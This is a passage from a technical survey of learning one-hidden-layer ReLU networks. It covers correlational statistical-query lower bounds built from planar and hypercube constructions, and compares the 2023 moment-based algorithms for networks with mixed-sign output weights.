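2·1⁴ + 2·0⁴ − 4·(1/√2)⁴ = 1,

so order 4 is the first at which the moments are not all zero.

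To find the size of f, write x in polar coordinates with radius r and angle φ. For φ between 0 and 45 degrees, f equals x_1 + x_2 − √2·x_1, which is

r·sin(φ − 22.5°)/cos(22.5°).

So f rises from −0.41r on the axis to 0.41r on the diagonal, falls back to −0.41r at 90 degrees, and then repeats. Between the axis and the diagonal, the mean of sin²(φ − 22.5°) is 0.0498. Since cos²(22.5°) is 0.854 and the mean of r² is 2, the mean of f² is 2 × 0.0498/0.854, or about 0.117. Order 4 accounts for about 45 per cent of this, and higher even orders for the rest.

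### More neurons, higher orders

Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same pattern with k = 2s neurons, where s is even. Neighboring hidden weight vectors are 180/s degrees apart in a plane, and the output weights again alternate between 1 and −1. The eight-neuron network is the case s = 4.

Rotating the plane by 180/s degrees moves every neuron onto a neighbour with the opposite output weight, so it turns f into −f. On a circle, any reasonable function is a sum of waves cos(jφ) and sin(jφ). The rotation reverses the sign of only the waves with j = s, 3s, 5s and so on, so f contains no others. A polynomial in x_1 and x_2 of degree less than s contains only waves with j less than s, so its average product with f is zero, and hence so are all moments of f up to order s − 1.

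The introduction of the 2020 paper gives this number, s − 1, but according to one of its lemmas, the order-s tensor sum vanishes too. The lemma is off by one, because for s = 2 the four-neuron network is |x_1| − |x_2|, and its order-2 tensor sum has 2 and −2 on the diagonal. The proof of the main bound works with s − 1.

If s is odd, opposite neurons have opposite output weights. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the network is then linear, and for s ≥ 3 it is zero because f contains no wave with j = 1. The case s = 3 appeared earlier as the difference between the two networks with vectors at 120 degrees, which compute the same function.

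The cancellation also makes f smaller as the number of neurons grows. The calculation for eight neurons extends to any even s and gives

mean of f² = (1 − (s/π)·sin(π/s))/cos²(π/(2s)),

which is close to 1.64/s² for large s. If we rescale the network so that the absolute values of its output weights sum to 1, its root-mean-square size is about 2.6/k². A learner that is allowed a larger error than this can simply output zero. On this scale, the construction is therefore hard only for ε below order 1/k². For ε = 0.01, predicting zero is accurate enough whenever the network has more than 16 neurons.

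*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) gives a lower bound of order 1/k on the size of the rescaled network, but this bound is too large. The proof approximates certain binomial coefficients from order 50k upwards, but for large k the approximation holds only from about order k². The later results need only a lower bound of order 1/k⁶, which still holds.

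### Hiding the plane

A learner that knows the plane has only a two-dimensional problem to solve. The difficulty comes from placing the plane at random in d dimensions. For two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, let

F(x) = f(u·x, v·x)/√(mean of f²).

This is a network with k neurons whose hidden weight vectors all lie in the plane of u and v. Its output has mean square 1, so errors are now relative to the size of the output.

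Let G be another such network with a different plane, and let ρ be the largest inner product between a unit vector in one plane and a unit vector in the other. For single neurons with weight vectors w and w', the average of h_m(w·x)·h_m(w'·x) is (w·w')^m, which is at most ρ^m in absolute value. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the same factor applies to entire networks. The correlation between the degree-m parts of F and G is at most ρ^m times the mean square of the degree-m part of F. Since F has no part of degree below s,

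|E[F(x)G(x)]| ≤ ρ^s.

Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, so two random planes give networks with a correlation of about d^(−s/2). Much larger inner products are so rare that, for every c between 0 and 1/2, we can choose at least 2^(Ω(d^c)) planes for which every pair has ρ at most a constant times d^(c−1/2). The correlation between any two of the corresponding networks is then at most about d^(−s(1/2−c)), an upper bound we call γ.

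### Counting the queries

Suppose the learner receives the answer 0 to every query q. This answer is valid for a network F unless the average of F(x)q(x) differs from 0 by more than the tolerance τ, in which case q rules F out. The key step is to show that one query cannot rule out many networks.

Let F_1, …, F_n be networks whose averages with q all exceed τ. Since q lies between −1 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

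nτ < E[q·(F_1 + … + F_n)] ≤ √(E[(F_1 + … + F_n)²]) ≤ √(n + n²γ).

The last step holds because each of the n squares has mean 1 and each of the fewer than n² cross terms has mean at most γ. If τ² = 2γ, squaring both ends gives n < 1/γ. The same argument applies to averages below −τ, so each query rules out fewer than 2/γ networks.

The learner therefore needs about Nγ/2 queries to narrow the family of N networks down to one. As long as two networks F and G remain, the L2 distance between them is at least √(2 − 2γ), or about 1.41, so any predictor has an error of about 0.7 or more on one of them. Predicting zero, which requires no data, has an error of 1.

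For example, with eight neurons and d = 10 million, a union bound over random planes shows there are more than 10²⁶ planes with ρ at most 0.01 for every pair, so γ is 10⁻⁸. A query with tolerance 0.00014 takes about 50 million examples and rules out fewer than 200 million networks. The learner would need more than 10¹⁷ such queries.

In general, N is exponential in a power of d, while 1/γ is only about d^(s/2). This gives the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues. A CSQ algorithm that learns every mixed-sign network with k neurons to a small constant relative error must either make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or use a query with tolerance d^(−Ω(k)). Once k exceeds a certain power of d, the required tolerance stops shrinking at 2^(−d^Ω(1)), because the number of available planes limits the argument.

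Both 2020 papers state the counting step in terms of the statistical dimension of a family of functions. At threshold γ', this is the largest number D such that every subfamily containing at least a 1/D share of the functions has average correlation at most γ', including each function's correlation with itself. A learner that uses only correlational queries of tolerance √γ' then needs on the order of D queries. In the family above, any n networks have average correlation at most γ + 1/n, so the statistical dimension at threshold 2γ is at least Nγ. Goel and colleagues credit the short proof of the general statement to Szörényi.

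### From tolerance to examples

The tolerance in the counting argument is about √γ. If we ignore c and constant factors, this is d^(−s/4), or d^(−k/8). Estimating one average this accurately takes about d^(k/4) examples. For d = 1,000, that is 10⁶ examples at k = 8, 10¹⁵ at k = 20 and 10³⁰ at k = 40. For a fixed number of neurons the bound is polynomial in d, but its degree grows in proportion to k. The next section describes algorithms whose complexity is close to this bound.

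These numbers are how many examples are needed to answer the queries by averaging. They are not lower bounds for an unrestricted learner, since brute-force search over all networks needs only polynomially many examples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the grid search for positive weights can also run on correlational queries, so the theorem shows that networks with mixed signs are harder to learn than those with positive weights within the CSQ model. The fully polynomial algorithms of Zheng and others have since widened the gap.

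The theorem does not contradict the tensor methods for well-separated neurons with mixed signs. The hidden weight vectors of the hard networks all lie in a single plane, so their condition number κ is infinite.

### Parity signs on a hypercube

The construction of Goel and colleagues hides a set S of ℓ out of d coordinates instead of a plane. The network has k = 2^ℓ neurons, one for each way to assign signs to the coordinates in S. Each neuron's hidden weight vector has entries ±1/√ℓ on S, with the assigned signs, and zeros elsewhere, so the vectors point to the corners of a hypercube. The neuron's output weight is the product of its ℓ signs.

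For ℓ = 2 and S = {1, 2}, the network is

(|x_1 + x_2| − |x_1 − x_2|)/√2,

which is |x_1| − |x_2| rotated by 45 degrees. The two constructions therefore agree for four neurons, but they differ for larger networks.

Changing the sign of one coordinate in S swaps neurons with opposite output weights, so it reverses the sign of the network's output. Changing the sign of a coordinate outside S has no effect. If S and T are two different sets of size ℓ, some coordinate belongs to S but not to T. Changing its sign reverses the sign of the product of the two networks' outputs and leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the average of the product is exactly zero. This proof works for any input distribution that stays the same when coordinates change sign.

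There are (d choose ℓ) such networks. Once we scale each network to mean square 1, the counting argument with exact orthogonality shows that a query of tolerance τ rules out at most 2/τ² of them. For d = 1,000 and k = 1,024, we have ℓ = 10 and about 2.6 × 10²³ networks. At a tolerance of one in a million, which takes about 10¹² examples per query, the learner needs more than 10¹¹ queries. In general, it needs d^Ω(log k) queries, even at tolerances as small as d^(−Ω(log k)).

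This bound is quasi-polynomial in k, whereas the bound from the planar construction is exponential, because the hypercube network has nonzero moments at a much lower order. Every term in its expansion contains an odd power of each coordinate in S, so the lowest order is ℓ = log₂ k. (As with s, ℓ must be even for ReLUs.) However, the hypercube networks are larger. The table compares the two constructions after rescaling the output weights so that their absolute values sum to 1.

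| Neurons k | Lowest nonzero order, plane | Lowest nonzero order, hypercube | Root-mean-square size, plane | Root-mean-square size, hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 0.010 | at least 0.02 |
| 64 | 32 | 6 | 0.0006 | at least 0.005 |
| 256 | 128 | 8 | 0.00004 | at least 0.001 |

The planar construction gives the stronger bound even when we fix the target error ε on this scale, because its lowest nonzero order can be about 1/√ε, compared with a multiple of log(1/ε) for the hypercube.

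### Queries that use the label in other ways

When the labels are real numbers, a large family of orthogonal functions does not rule out an efficient algorithm that uses general statistical queries, such as averages involving the squared label y².

Products of coordinates are a simple example. Suppose the label is the product of 10 unknown coordinates out of 1,000. There are 2.6 × 10²³ possible products, all orthogonal to each other, so the counting argument shows that a learner needs more than 10¹⁹ correlational queries of tolerance 0.01. But the average of y²x_i² is 3 if coordinate i is in the product and 1 if it is not. A thousand queries about the squared label, one for each coordinate and with very large values cut off, are therefore enough to identify the product. The tolerance they need depends on the number of coordinates in the product but not on d. Goel and colleagues make the same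 point with Hermite polynomials, citing efficient statistical query algorithms by Andoni and others.

Orthogonality means that the average of F(x)G(x) is zero. It doesn't restrict F² or G² in this way, and they can have quite different averages with functions of x. An algorithm can find the eight-neuron network's plane from such averages of its squared output, so that network is hard only for CSQ algorithms.

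The situation changes when the labels can only be 1 or −1. Suppose that y is random and its average at input x is g(x), where g is the network's output after a function such as tanh has squeezed it into the range from −1 to 1. Any query function then splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = ½(q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)) + ½y·(q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)).

The first part does not involve the label, so the learner can compute its average from the known distribution of x. The second is the label times a function of x, so every statistical query is equivalent to a correlational one. Since y² is always 1, it gives the learner no information.

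Goel and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound for all statistical query algorithms. With labels from the hypercube networks, an algorithm needs d^Ω(log k) queries of tolerance d^(−Ω(log k)) to predict the label better than random guessing by even a fixed negative power of k. The proof shows that an algorithm with this advantage could distinguish the network's labels from random ones, then applies the counting argument to that task. For the planar networks, the bound is again exponential in k. To estimate g with an L2 error of order 1/k⁶, an algorithm must make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or use tolerance d^(−Ω(k)).

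Goel, Gollakota and Klivans derive from this a lower bound for learning a single ReLU with arbitrary labels. They assume an algorithm that finds a predictor whose correlation with the labels is within ε of the best ReLU's. Starting from any predictor, they use the labels to compute how to change it, run the assumed algorithm to find a function that matches this change, and mix that function into the predictor. Repeating these steps would learn the planar networks with ±1 labels, which is hard. So any such algorithm must make at least 2^(d^c)·ε queries or use tolerance d^(−(1/ε)^b), for some positive constants b and c. The bound holds for all statistical queries. A simple algorithm that estimates all low-order Hermite coefficients makes d^O(ε^(−4/3)) queries.

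### Gradient descent

Gradient descent on squared loss needs only correlational queries, so the lower bound applies to it even when the network being trained has many more than k neurons. Training a larger network uses more queries per step, one for each parameter, but the extra queries help only if the number of parameters is enormous.

The accuracy of the gradients also matters, because the later digits of an exact average could contain information that no reasonable number of examples would reveal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) handles this by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to every parameter at each step. Suppose the model has p parameters and training takes T steps. If a CSQ algorithm estimates each coordinate of the gradient to within τ, its estimate of the whole gradient is off by at most √p·τ. When this error is much smaller than ν, the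 noise distributions around the true and estimated steps overlap almost completely. We can therefore draw the two steps jointly so that they are identical except with probability at most √p·τ/(2ν), up to a factor for the step size.

Adding up these probabilities over T steps shows that a tolerance of about δν/(T√p) is enough to reproduce the entire training run with probability 1 − δ. For a million parameters, a million steps, ν = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, this tolerance is 10⁻¹³. By the lower bound, learning with d = 1,000 and k = 40 requires a tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁵ or an exponential number of queries, again ignoring constants. Such a training run would therefore fail on some of the planar networks.

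When labels are real numbers, whether the lower bound applies depends on the loss. It does not cover gradient descent on the absolute error |h(x) − y|, because the gradient depends on whether h(x) is larger than y, and estimating it requires queries that are not correlational. With ±1 labels, the result for all statistical queries applies to gradient descent on any loss that can be computed in polynomial time.

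Goel and colleagues also trained networks on their hypercube functions. In one experiment, the target had 14 inputs and 256 ReLUs, and the trained network had 1,280 ReLUs and 20,481 parameters. Gradient descent on 6,000 examples brought the training error close to zero, but the error on new examples stayed high. This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because a network with more than three parameters per example can easily overfit. The problem is also small enough for a direct search, since the hidden set contains 8 of the 14 coordinates and there are only 3,003 possible targets.

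These bounds do not cover stochastic gradient descent on single examples. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional lower bound for that method would prove P ≠ NP, because a contrived version of it can simulate any polynomial-time learner.

In one classic problem, algorithms that use individual examples can do much better than those that use only averages. The inputs are d random signs, and the label is the product of an unknown subset of them. These products are orthogonal, so statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries or exponentially small tolerance. But each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown subset, and Gaussian elimination can usually find the subset from slightly more than d examples. This method fails if each label is flipped with a constant probability below one half, because the equations become inconsistent. For this noisy case,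 Zhao cites an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that takes 2^O(d/log d) time.

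## Mixed signs: algorithms that nearly match the lower bound

The CSQ lower bound allows algorithms that are polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed k, but before 2023 nobody had found one that worked for mixed signs and arbitrary hidden weight vectors. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the first, with an exponent that grows faster than any polynomial in k. Two papers dated one day apart in July 2023 then reduced the exponent, one to O(k²) and the other to O(k). All three algorithms use the labels only through correlations, so the d^Ω(k) lower bound applies to them.

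We again assume that the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1. The first two algorithms also subtract the linear part of the network and look for each hidden weight vector only up to sign.

### Making the signs agree

With mixed signs, the order-2 matrix M can be zero even though the network is not. Chen, Dou and colleagues therefore use a whole family of matrices. They draw a random unit vector u and contract the moment tensor of each even order m with u until two indices remain. If z_i stands for w_i·u, the result, after division by the known Hermite coefficient, is

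M_m = a_1 z_1^(m−2) w_1w_1ᵀ + … + a_k z_k^(m−2) w_kw_kᵀ.

M_2 is the old matrix M. A weighted sum of these matrices has a simple form:

α_0M_2 + α_1M_4 + α_2M_6 + … = a_1 p(z_1²) w_1w_1ᵀ + … + a_k p(z_k²) w_kw_kᵀ,

where p(t) = α_0 + α_1t + α_2t² + … . Suppose that p(z_i²) is 1 for every neuron with a positive output weight and −1 for every neuron with a negative one. Then every term on the right has a positive coefficient, and the subspace method for positive output weights applies to the combined matrix.

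The four-neuron network from the section on positive weights is an example. Its output weights are 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −1 on the two diagonal vectors, so M_2 is zero. For u = (1, 0), the values of z_i² are 1 and 0 for the first pair and 1/2 for both diagonal vectors. The polynomial p(t) = 1 − 8t + 8t² equals 1 at 0 and 1, and −1 at 1/2, matching the output weights. M_4 has diagonal entries 1/2 and −1/2, and M_6 has 3/4 and −1/4. The combination M_2 − 8M_4 + 8M_6 is therefore twice the identity matrix, which is what M would be if all four output weights were 1.

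A polynomial of degree k − 1 can take any prescribed values at k distinct points, so matrices up to order 2k are enough in principle. The learner doesn't know the signs or the z_i, but it can try all coefficients α on a fine grid. However, the coefficients may be enormous, and they multiply the estimation errors in the matrices.

### Merging close neurons requires a gap

Suppose two neurons have output weights of opposite sign and z² values of 0.64 and 0.65. Then p must drop from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.01, so its slope must reach −200 somewhere. The closer the two values are, the larger the coefficients of p must be.

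For prediction, the learner could treat two such neurons as one whose output weight is the sum of theirs. The random projection onto u shows which neurons are close. Chen, Dou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 4/5, this projection shrinks the distances between all pairs of hidden weight vectors by similar factors, between √d and k²√d up to constants and a logarithm.

However, merging introduces its own error. If the merged groups are at least γ apart, the coefficients of p can be as large as about (1/γ)^(2k−2). Merging neurons at distance δ changes the matrices by an amount proportional to δ, and the coefficients multiply this change, so δ must be smaller than a high power of γ. Chen, Dou and colleagues use a threshold T(γ) of about (γ/d)^O(k) and look for a scale γ at which no two neurons are between T(γ) and γ apart.

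Such a scale always exists, but it may be extremely small. We start with a scale of about ε and apply T repeatedly. Whenever a scale γ fails, some neurons in the same group at γ are in separate groups at the next smaller scale T(γ), so the number of groups grows by at least one. There are at most k groups, so at most k − 1 scales can fail. But each application of T multiplies the exponent by a multiple of k, so the last scale can be as small as (ε/d)^(k^O(k)). The moments must be similarly accurate, which takes (d/ε)^(k^O(k)) examples and time.

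This bound is nearly tight if one scale must work for all the neurons. For example, take ten neurons, ignore d and let T(γ) = γ¹⁰. Suppose the first two z_i are 0.1 apart and each further distance is slightly larger than the tenth power of the previous one. The distances are then about 10⁻¹, 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and so on. Any γ between two consecutive distances fails because the smaller distance is larger than γ¹⁰. The largest scale below 0.1 that works for all ten neurons is the ninth distance, about 10^(−10⁸).

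### Learning some of the neurons first

In this example, the first neuron is at least 0.1 from all the others, so a learner could find it at a scale of 0.1 and learn the rest later. Chen, Dou and colleagues build a multi-stage algorithm on this idea. To learn neuron i, the algorithm needs only a scale γ at which every other neuron is either within T(γ) of neuron i or at least γ away from it.

A halving argument shows that some neuron always has such a scale and that the scale is not too small. If all the remaining neurons are within about ε of each other, a two-neuron network approximates them and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, some gap between consecutive z_i is at least about ε/k. If all the gaps on the side with fewer neurons are tiny, the neurons on that side form a tight group far from the others. If not, one of those gaps splits the side in two, and we repeat the argument with the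 smaller part and a smaller scale.

The number of neurons at least halves each time, so T is applied at most log₂ k times and the scale is at least (ε/d)^(k^O(log k)). For example, suppose there are ten neurons, T(γ) = γ¹⁰ and the first gap is 0.1. The successive parts then have at most 5, 2 and 1 neurons, so some neuron has a suitable scale of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or larger, compared with 10^(−10⁸) for a common scale.

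If the output weights in the neuron's group nearly cancel, the group contributes almost nothing and the learner can ignore it. Otherwise, the neuron has a detectable effect on at least one of the matrices M_2, M_4, …, M_(2k+2). The learner takes the top k singular vectors of each matrix. Together these span a subspace of at most k² + k dimensions that contains a close approximation to the neuron's hidden weight vector. The learner finds this approximation by a grid search in the subspace and uses a second grid to find the output weight.

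The first nonzero sum of a_i z_i^(2n) over the neurons can be very small. For example, let four neurons have output weights a_i proportional to 1, −3, 3 and −1, with z_i² equal to 1, 1 − γ, 1 − 2γ and 1 − 3γ. The sums are zero for n = 0, 1 and 2, and the sum for n = 3 is proportional to 6γ³, which is 0.000006 when γ = 0.01. With k neurons in the same pattern, the first nonzero sum is proportional to γ^(k−1), so the estimates have to be at least that accurate.

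After each stage, the learner subtracts the neurons it has found and continues with the remaining network. It can't identify which grid points are correct, so it tries every combination of choices and finally keeps the network that predicts fresh examples best.

An error of ξ in one stage can grow to ξ^(1/k^O(log k)) in the next, apart from factors polynomial in d and 1/ε. If this power were 1/100, an error of 10⁻²⁰⁰ would become 0.01 after one stage. To be 0.01 after two stages, the error would have to start at 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Learning one neuron per stage could take k stages, which would lose the whole advantage over a common scale.

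Chen, Dou and colleagues show that O(log k) stages are enough. One stage can learn many groups at once, each at its own scale. Removing these groups widens the gaps around the remaining neurons, so those that had no suitable scale before may now have one. They model this process as a game on the list of gaps and give a strategy that finishes in O(log k) moves.

The exponent is therefore a product of O(log k) factors of size k^O(log k), which gives the theorem. The algorithm learns any mixed-sign network with

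(d/ε)^(k^O(log² k))

examples and time. In this theorem ε bounds the squared error, but converting it to L2 error changes only the constant in the exponent. The result also holds for labels with independent mean-zero noise of bounded variance.

### One stage is enough

*A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (Chen and Narayanan, 2023) proved that the matrices from the first stage already contain enough information to learn the whole network. The proof uses a single distance Δ, polynomial in ε, 1/d and 1/k. It sorts the z_i and starts a new cluster wherever consecutive values differ by more than Δ. Neurons in the same cluster can be any distance apart up to kΔ, so the proof needs no gap between "close" and "far".

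The key is a different polynomial. Let t_i = z_i², and let I be one of the clusters. Chen and Narayanan define

p(t) = ∏_(j not in I) [1 − ∏_(i in I) (t − t_i)/(t_j − t_i)].

At a point t_i in the cluster, the product inside every bracket has a zero factor, so every bracket is 1 and p(t_i) = 1. At a point t_j outside the cluster, the product inside the bracket for j is 1, so that bracket is 0 and p(t_j) = 0. Every difference in the denominators is between a point in the cluster and a point outside it, and is at least Δ², so the coefficients are at most (1/Δ)^O(k²), no matter how close together the neurons in the cluster are.

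For example, let the cluster consist of 0.64 and 0.65, and let the only other point be 0.25. Then

p(t) = 1 − (t − 0.64)(t − 0.65)/0.156,

which is about −1.67 + 8.27t − 6.41t². If we move the second point from 0.65 to 0.640001, the coefficients hardly change.

The combination of matrices given by p is exactly the sum of a_i w_iw_iᵀ over the neurons in I. Chen and Narayanan merge these neurons into one only after forming this combination, so the large coefficients never multiply the merging error. The multi-stage approach needs a wide gap because it merges first, and the coefficients then magnify the error.

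The learner estimates M_m for all even m up to 2k² + 2 and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are clearly larger than the estimation error. It combines these eigenvectors into a subspace V, leaving out directions in which they have almost no weight. It does not need to compute p or find the clusters. Every eigenvector it keeps is close to the hidden subspace, which Chen and Narayanan use to show that V has at most k dimensions.

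Directions perpendicular to V contribute almost nothing to any of the matrices, and therefore to the combination given by p. If the output weights in a cluster have a sum larger than about ε/k in absolute value, the cluster's hidden weight vectors must be close to V. The learner can ignore the other clusters. It finishes with a grid search over V, like the 2020 algorithm for positive weights, but it also allows negative output weights.

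The theorem gives a bound of (dk/ε)^O(k²) on both the number of examples and the running time. The k² in the exponent comes partly from the polynomial, whose degree |I|(k − |I|) can be as large as k²/4. The learner therefore needs moments of order up to about k² and must estimate them very accurately. The grid search, like the one from 2020, also has (k/ε)^O(k²) candidates, but this affects only the running time.

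The degree is quadratic in k only if one cluster contains many neurons and many others lie outside it. If all the hidden weight vectors are well separated up to sign, every cluster has a single member and the degree is only k − 1. Chen and Narayanan point out that this applies to the planar networks behind the CSQ lower bound, whose neighbouring directions are about 1/k apart. These networks also have a two-dimensional hidden subspace, so the grid search takes less computation. Their exponent drops from O(k²) to O(k), in line with the lower bound.

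Chen and Narayanan note that the learner can find the candidate h with the smallest squared error by choosing the one with the largest average of 2y·h(x) − h(x)², which uses the label only through a correlation. Computing the squared error itself would also require the average of y², which is not a correlational query, but this term is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the choice.

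The chosen predictor is a linear function plus at most k absolute-value terms. Chen and Narayanan call their learner proper because this predictor is a linear combination of ReLUs. But it may need up to 2k + 2 ReLUs, so the learner is not proper in the stricter sense of returning at most k neurons.

### Finding a subspace without finding the neurons

Diakonikolas and Kane reduced the exponent to O(k) by giving up the search for individual neurons. Their algorithm has four steps.

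1. Estimate the moment tensors T_1, …, T_(4k) to within (ε/k)^(Ck), where C is a large constant.
2. For a vector v, let T_m v be the tensor T_m contracted once with v, and define Q(v) = ‖T_1v‖² + … + ‖T_(4k)v‖².
3. Let V be the span of the k eigenvectors of Q with the largest eigenvalues.
4. Project the inputs onto V and estimate the network's Hermite coefficients there, up to a degree D of order ε^(−4/3). The predictor is the resulting polynomial.

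If the moments were exact, Q would be zero in every direction perpendicular to the hidden subspace, so it would have at most k nonzero eigenvalues. With estimated moments, Q is still tiny in every direction perpendicular to V.

V may miss some of the hidden weight vectors. For example, two neurons with output weights 1/2 and −1/2 and an angle of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ between them almost cancel, and no realistic amount of data could reveal where they are. The predictor can be accurate without them, because their combined output is practically zero.

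Diakonikolas and Kane also prove the harder claim that checking moments only up to order 4k is enough. For k = 5 the check stops at order 20, although an error of 0.01 requires a polynomial of degree about 140. Their result guarantees that if the network does not depend on a direction at any order up to 20, it does not depend on it at higher orders, such as 100. The proof reduces to a statement about sums of powers.

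### The first k power sums control all later ones

Take real weights a_1, …, a_k and points r_1, …, r_k between −1 and 1, and let

S_n = a_1r_1ⁿ + … + a_kr_kⁿ.

If S_0, …, S_(k−1) are all small, then every later S_n is small too, up to a factor that grows polynomially in n for fixed k.

For example, let k = 2, with weights 1 and −1 at the points 0.9 and 0.8. The sums S_0 to S_3 are 0, 0.1, 0.17 and 0.217. They keep rising to 0.269 at n = 6 and then fall. Both points satisfy r² = 1.7r − 0.72, so

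S_(n+2) = 1.7·S_(n+1) − 0.72·S_n,

and the first two sums determine all the others. For instance, S_3 = 1.7 × 0.17 − 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.217. In the same way, k points always give a recurrence with k terms. But since its coefficients can be larger than 1, bounding each step separately gives an exponentially growing bound. The proof avoids this by expressing S_n directly in terms of the first k sums.

We can assume that the points are distinct, since the general case follows by continuity. Then there are unique numbers c_0, …, c_(k−1) such that

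rⁿ = c_0 + c_1r + … + c_(k−1)r^(k−1)

at each of the k points, because these are k independent linear equations for the c_s. Multiplying the equation for r_i by a_i and adding over i gives

S_n = c_0S_0 + c_1S_1 + … + c_(k−1)S_(k−1).

It remains to bound the c_s. By Cramer's rule, c_s is a ratio of two determinants. The rows of the denominator are (1, r_i, …, r_i^(k−1)), and in the numerator r_iⁿ replaces r_i^s. The denominator equals, up to sign, the product of all differences between the points, so it can be arbitrarily close to zero. But the numerator vanishes whenever two points coincide, because two of its rows are then equal. The numerator is a polynomial in the points, so it is divisible by every difference, and the denominator cancels.

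This leaves a polynomial in r_1, …, r_k. Up to sign, it is a Schur polynomial, so by a classical theorem its coefficients are all nonnegative. Since the points lie between −1 and 1, |c_s| is at most its value when every point equals 1. In the example with n = 3, c_1 is r_1² + r_1r_2 + r_2² and c_0 is −r_1r_2(r_1 + r_2). At 0.9 and 0.8, c_1 = 2.17, which again gives S_3 = 2.17 × 0.1 = 0.217. For any two points between −1 and 1, |c_1| is at most 3 and |c_0| is at most 2.

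The values at 1 have a simple interpretation. When all k points move to 1, the two sides of the equation for rⁿ agree at r = 1 together with their first k − 1 derivatives. This means that g(n) = c_0g(0) + … + c_(k−1)g(k−1) for every polynomial g of degree below k. So the c_s are the coefficients that extrapolate such a polynomial from its values at 0, …, k − 1 to its value at n. Lagrange's formula gives |c_s| as the product of (n − j)/|s − j| over all j from 0 to k − 1 except s, and this is at most (k−1 choose s)·(n choose k−1). Adding over s gives

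|S_n| ≤ 2^(k−1)·(n choose k−1)·max(|S_0|, …, |S_(k−1)|) for all n ≥ k.

Diakonikolas and Kane bound the Schur polynomials with a different formula and get (2k)^k instead of 2^(k−1). The difference does not affect their theorem.

### From power sums to the running time

The same bound holds if we replace the points with vectors w_i of length at most 1 and the ordinary powers with tensor powers. This is because contracting every index of the tensors with a vector u reduces the tensor identity to the identity for the numbers r_i = w_i·u, and symmetric tensors are equal if they agree after this contraction for every u.

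Diakonikolas and Kane apply this to the part of the moments that the projection onto V removes. If v_i is the projection of w_i onto V, this part is, up to the Hermite coefficient,

a_1(w_1^(⊗m) − v_1^(⊗m)) + … + a_k(w_k^(⊗m) − v_k^(⊗m)).

This is a sum of 2k tensor powers with signed weights. Above degree 1, the ReLU has only even moments, so we can treat w_i^(⊗2) and v_i^(⊗2) as the basic vectors. The first 2k sums of their powers then correspond to orders 0, 2, …, 4k − 2. These control all higher even orders, so the algorithm uses moments up to order 4k.

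At these low orders the difference is tiny because, in coordinates adapted to V, an entry is zero if all its indices belong to V, and every other entry involves a direction perpendicular to V, where Q is tiny. The power-sum bound then extends this estimate to order D, but multiplies it by a large factor. For k = 10 and order 140, the factor is 2¹⁹·(70 choose 19), or about 3 × 10²². In general it is at most (k/ε)^O(k), so an accuracy of (ε/k)^(Ck) in the first step is enough for large C.

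A tensor of order 4k has d^O(k) entries, and estimating it to this accuracy takes (dk/ε)^O(k) examples. The last step fits within the same bound because its polynomial has only k variables. For k = 5 and D = 140, the polynomial has about 500 million coefficients. The algorithm therefore learns any mixed-sign network to L2 error ε with (dk/ε)^O(k) examples and time. Independent mean-zero noise does not change this bound.

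The method returns a polynomial rather than a network, and evaluating it on a single new input can take (dk/ε)^O(k) steps. Diakonikolas and Kane believe that a modified version could return a sum of slightly smoothed ReLUs in time (dk/ε)^O(k²), but they do not prove it.

The table compares the exponents. The fourth column sets every unspecified constant to 1 and uses natural logarithms.

| Method | Examples and time | Highest moment order | Exponent for k = 10 |
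|---|---|---|---|
| Common scale with a gap | (d/ε)^(k^O(k)) | 2k | 10¹⁰ |
| Chen, Dou and colleagues | (d/ε)^(k^O(log² k)) | 2k + 2 | 2 × 10⁵ |
| Chen and Narayanan | (dk/ε)^O(k²) | 2k² + 2 | 100 |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | (dk/ε)^O(k) | 4k | 10 |

The two slowest methods use the lowest moment orders. They are slow because they need extreme accuracy, and the size of the tensors matters much less.

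### What "near-optimal" means

Diakonikolas and Kane call their algorithm near-optimal among CSQ algorithms because the exponent of d in the lower bound also grows in proportion to k.

The constants in the exponent are far apart, though. For d = 1,000 and k = 8, the lower bound of about d^(k/4) examples is 10⁶. The algorithm estimates a tensor of order 4k, which here has about 6 × 10⁶⁰ distinct entries, and the guarantee for estimating it requires at least that many examples. Some of this gap may come from the analysis. In the planar networks, all moments up to order k/2 − 1 vanish, so any method of this kind must use moments of order k/2 or higher, but nobody has shown that it needs order 4k.

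How closely the upper and lower bounds match also depends on the accuracy ε. The planar networks are hard only when ε is below about 1/k². For larger ε, a learner can skip the search for V and estimate all the Hermite coefficients up to degree D in the original d dimensions. This takes d^O(ε^(−4/3)) examples for fixed ε, regardless of k. For ε = 0.1, degree 8 is enough, so this method uses lower moment orders than Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm when k is at least 3. For ε = 0.01, k must be at least 36.

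Up to constants, the exponent of d is the smaller of k and ε^(−4/3) for the better of the two methods, and the smaller of k and ε^(−1/2) in the lower bound. These exponents match for narrow networks at high accuracy but differ for wide networks at moderate accuracy. The lower bound also does not show that the factor (1/ε)^O(k) is necessary.

In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues still listed (dk/ε)^O(k) as the best of the three 2023 bounds for general output weights. Algorithms outside the CSQ class can reduce the dependence on d to a fixed power, but their dependence on 1/ε is exponential. For example, *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) gives an algorithm that uses d²·2^O(k³/ε²) examples.

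## Getting past the lower bound by transforming the labels

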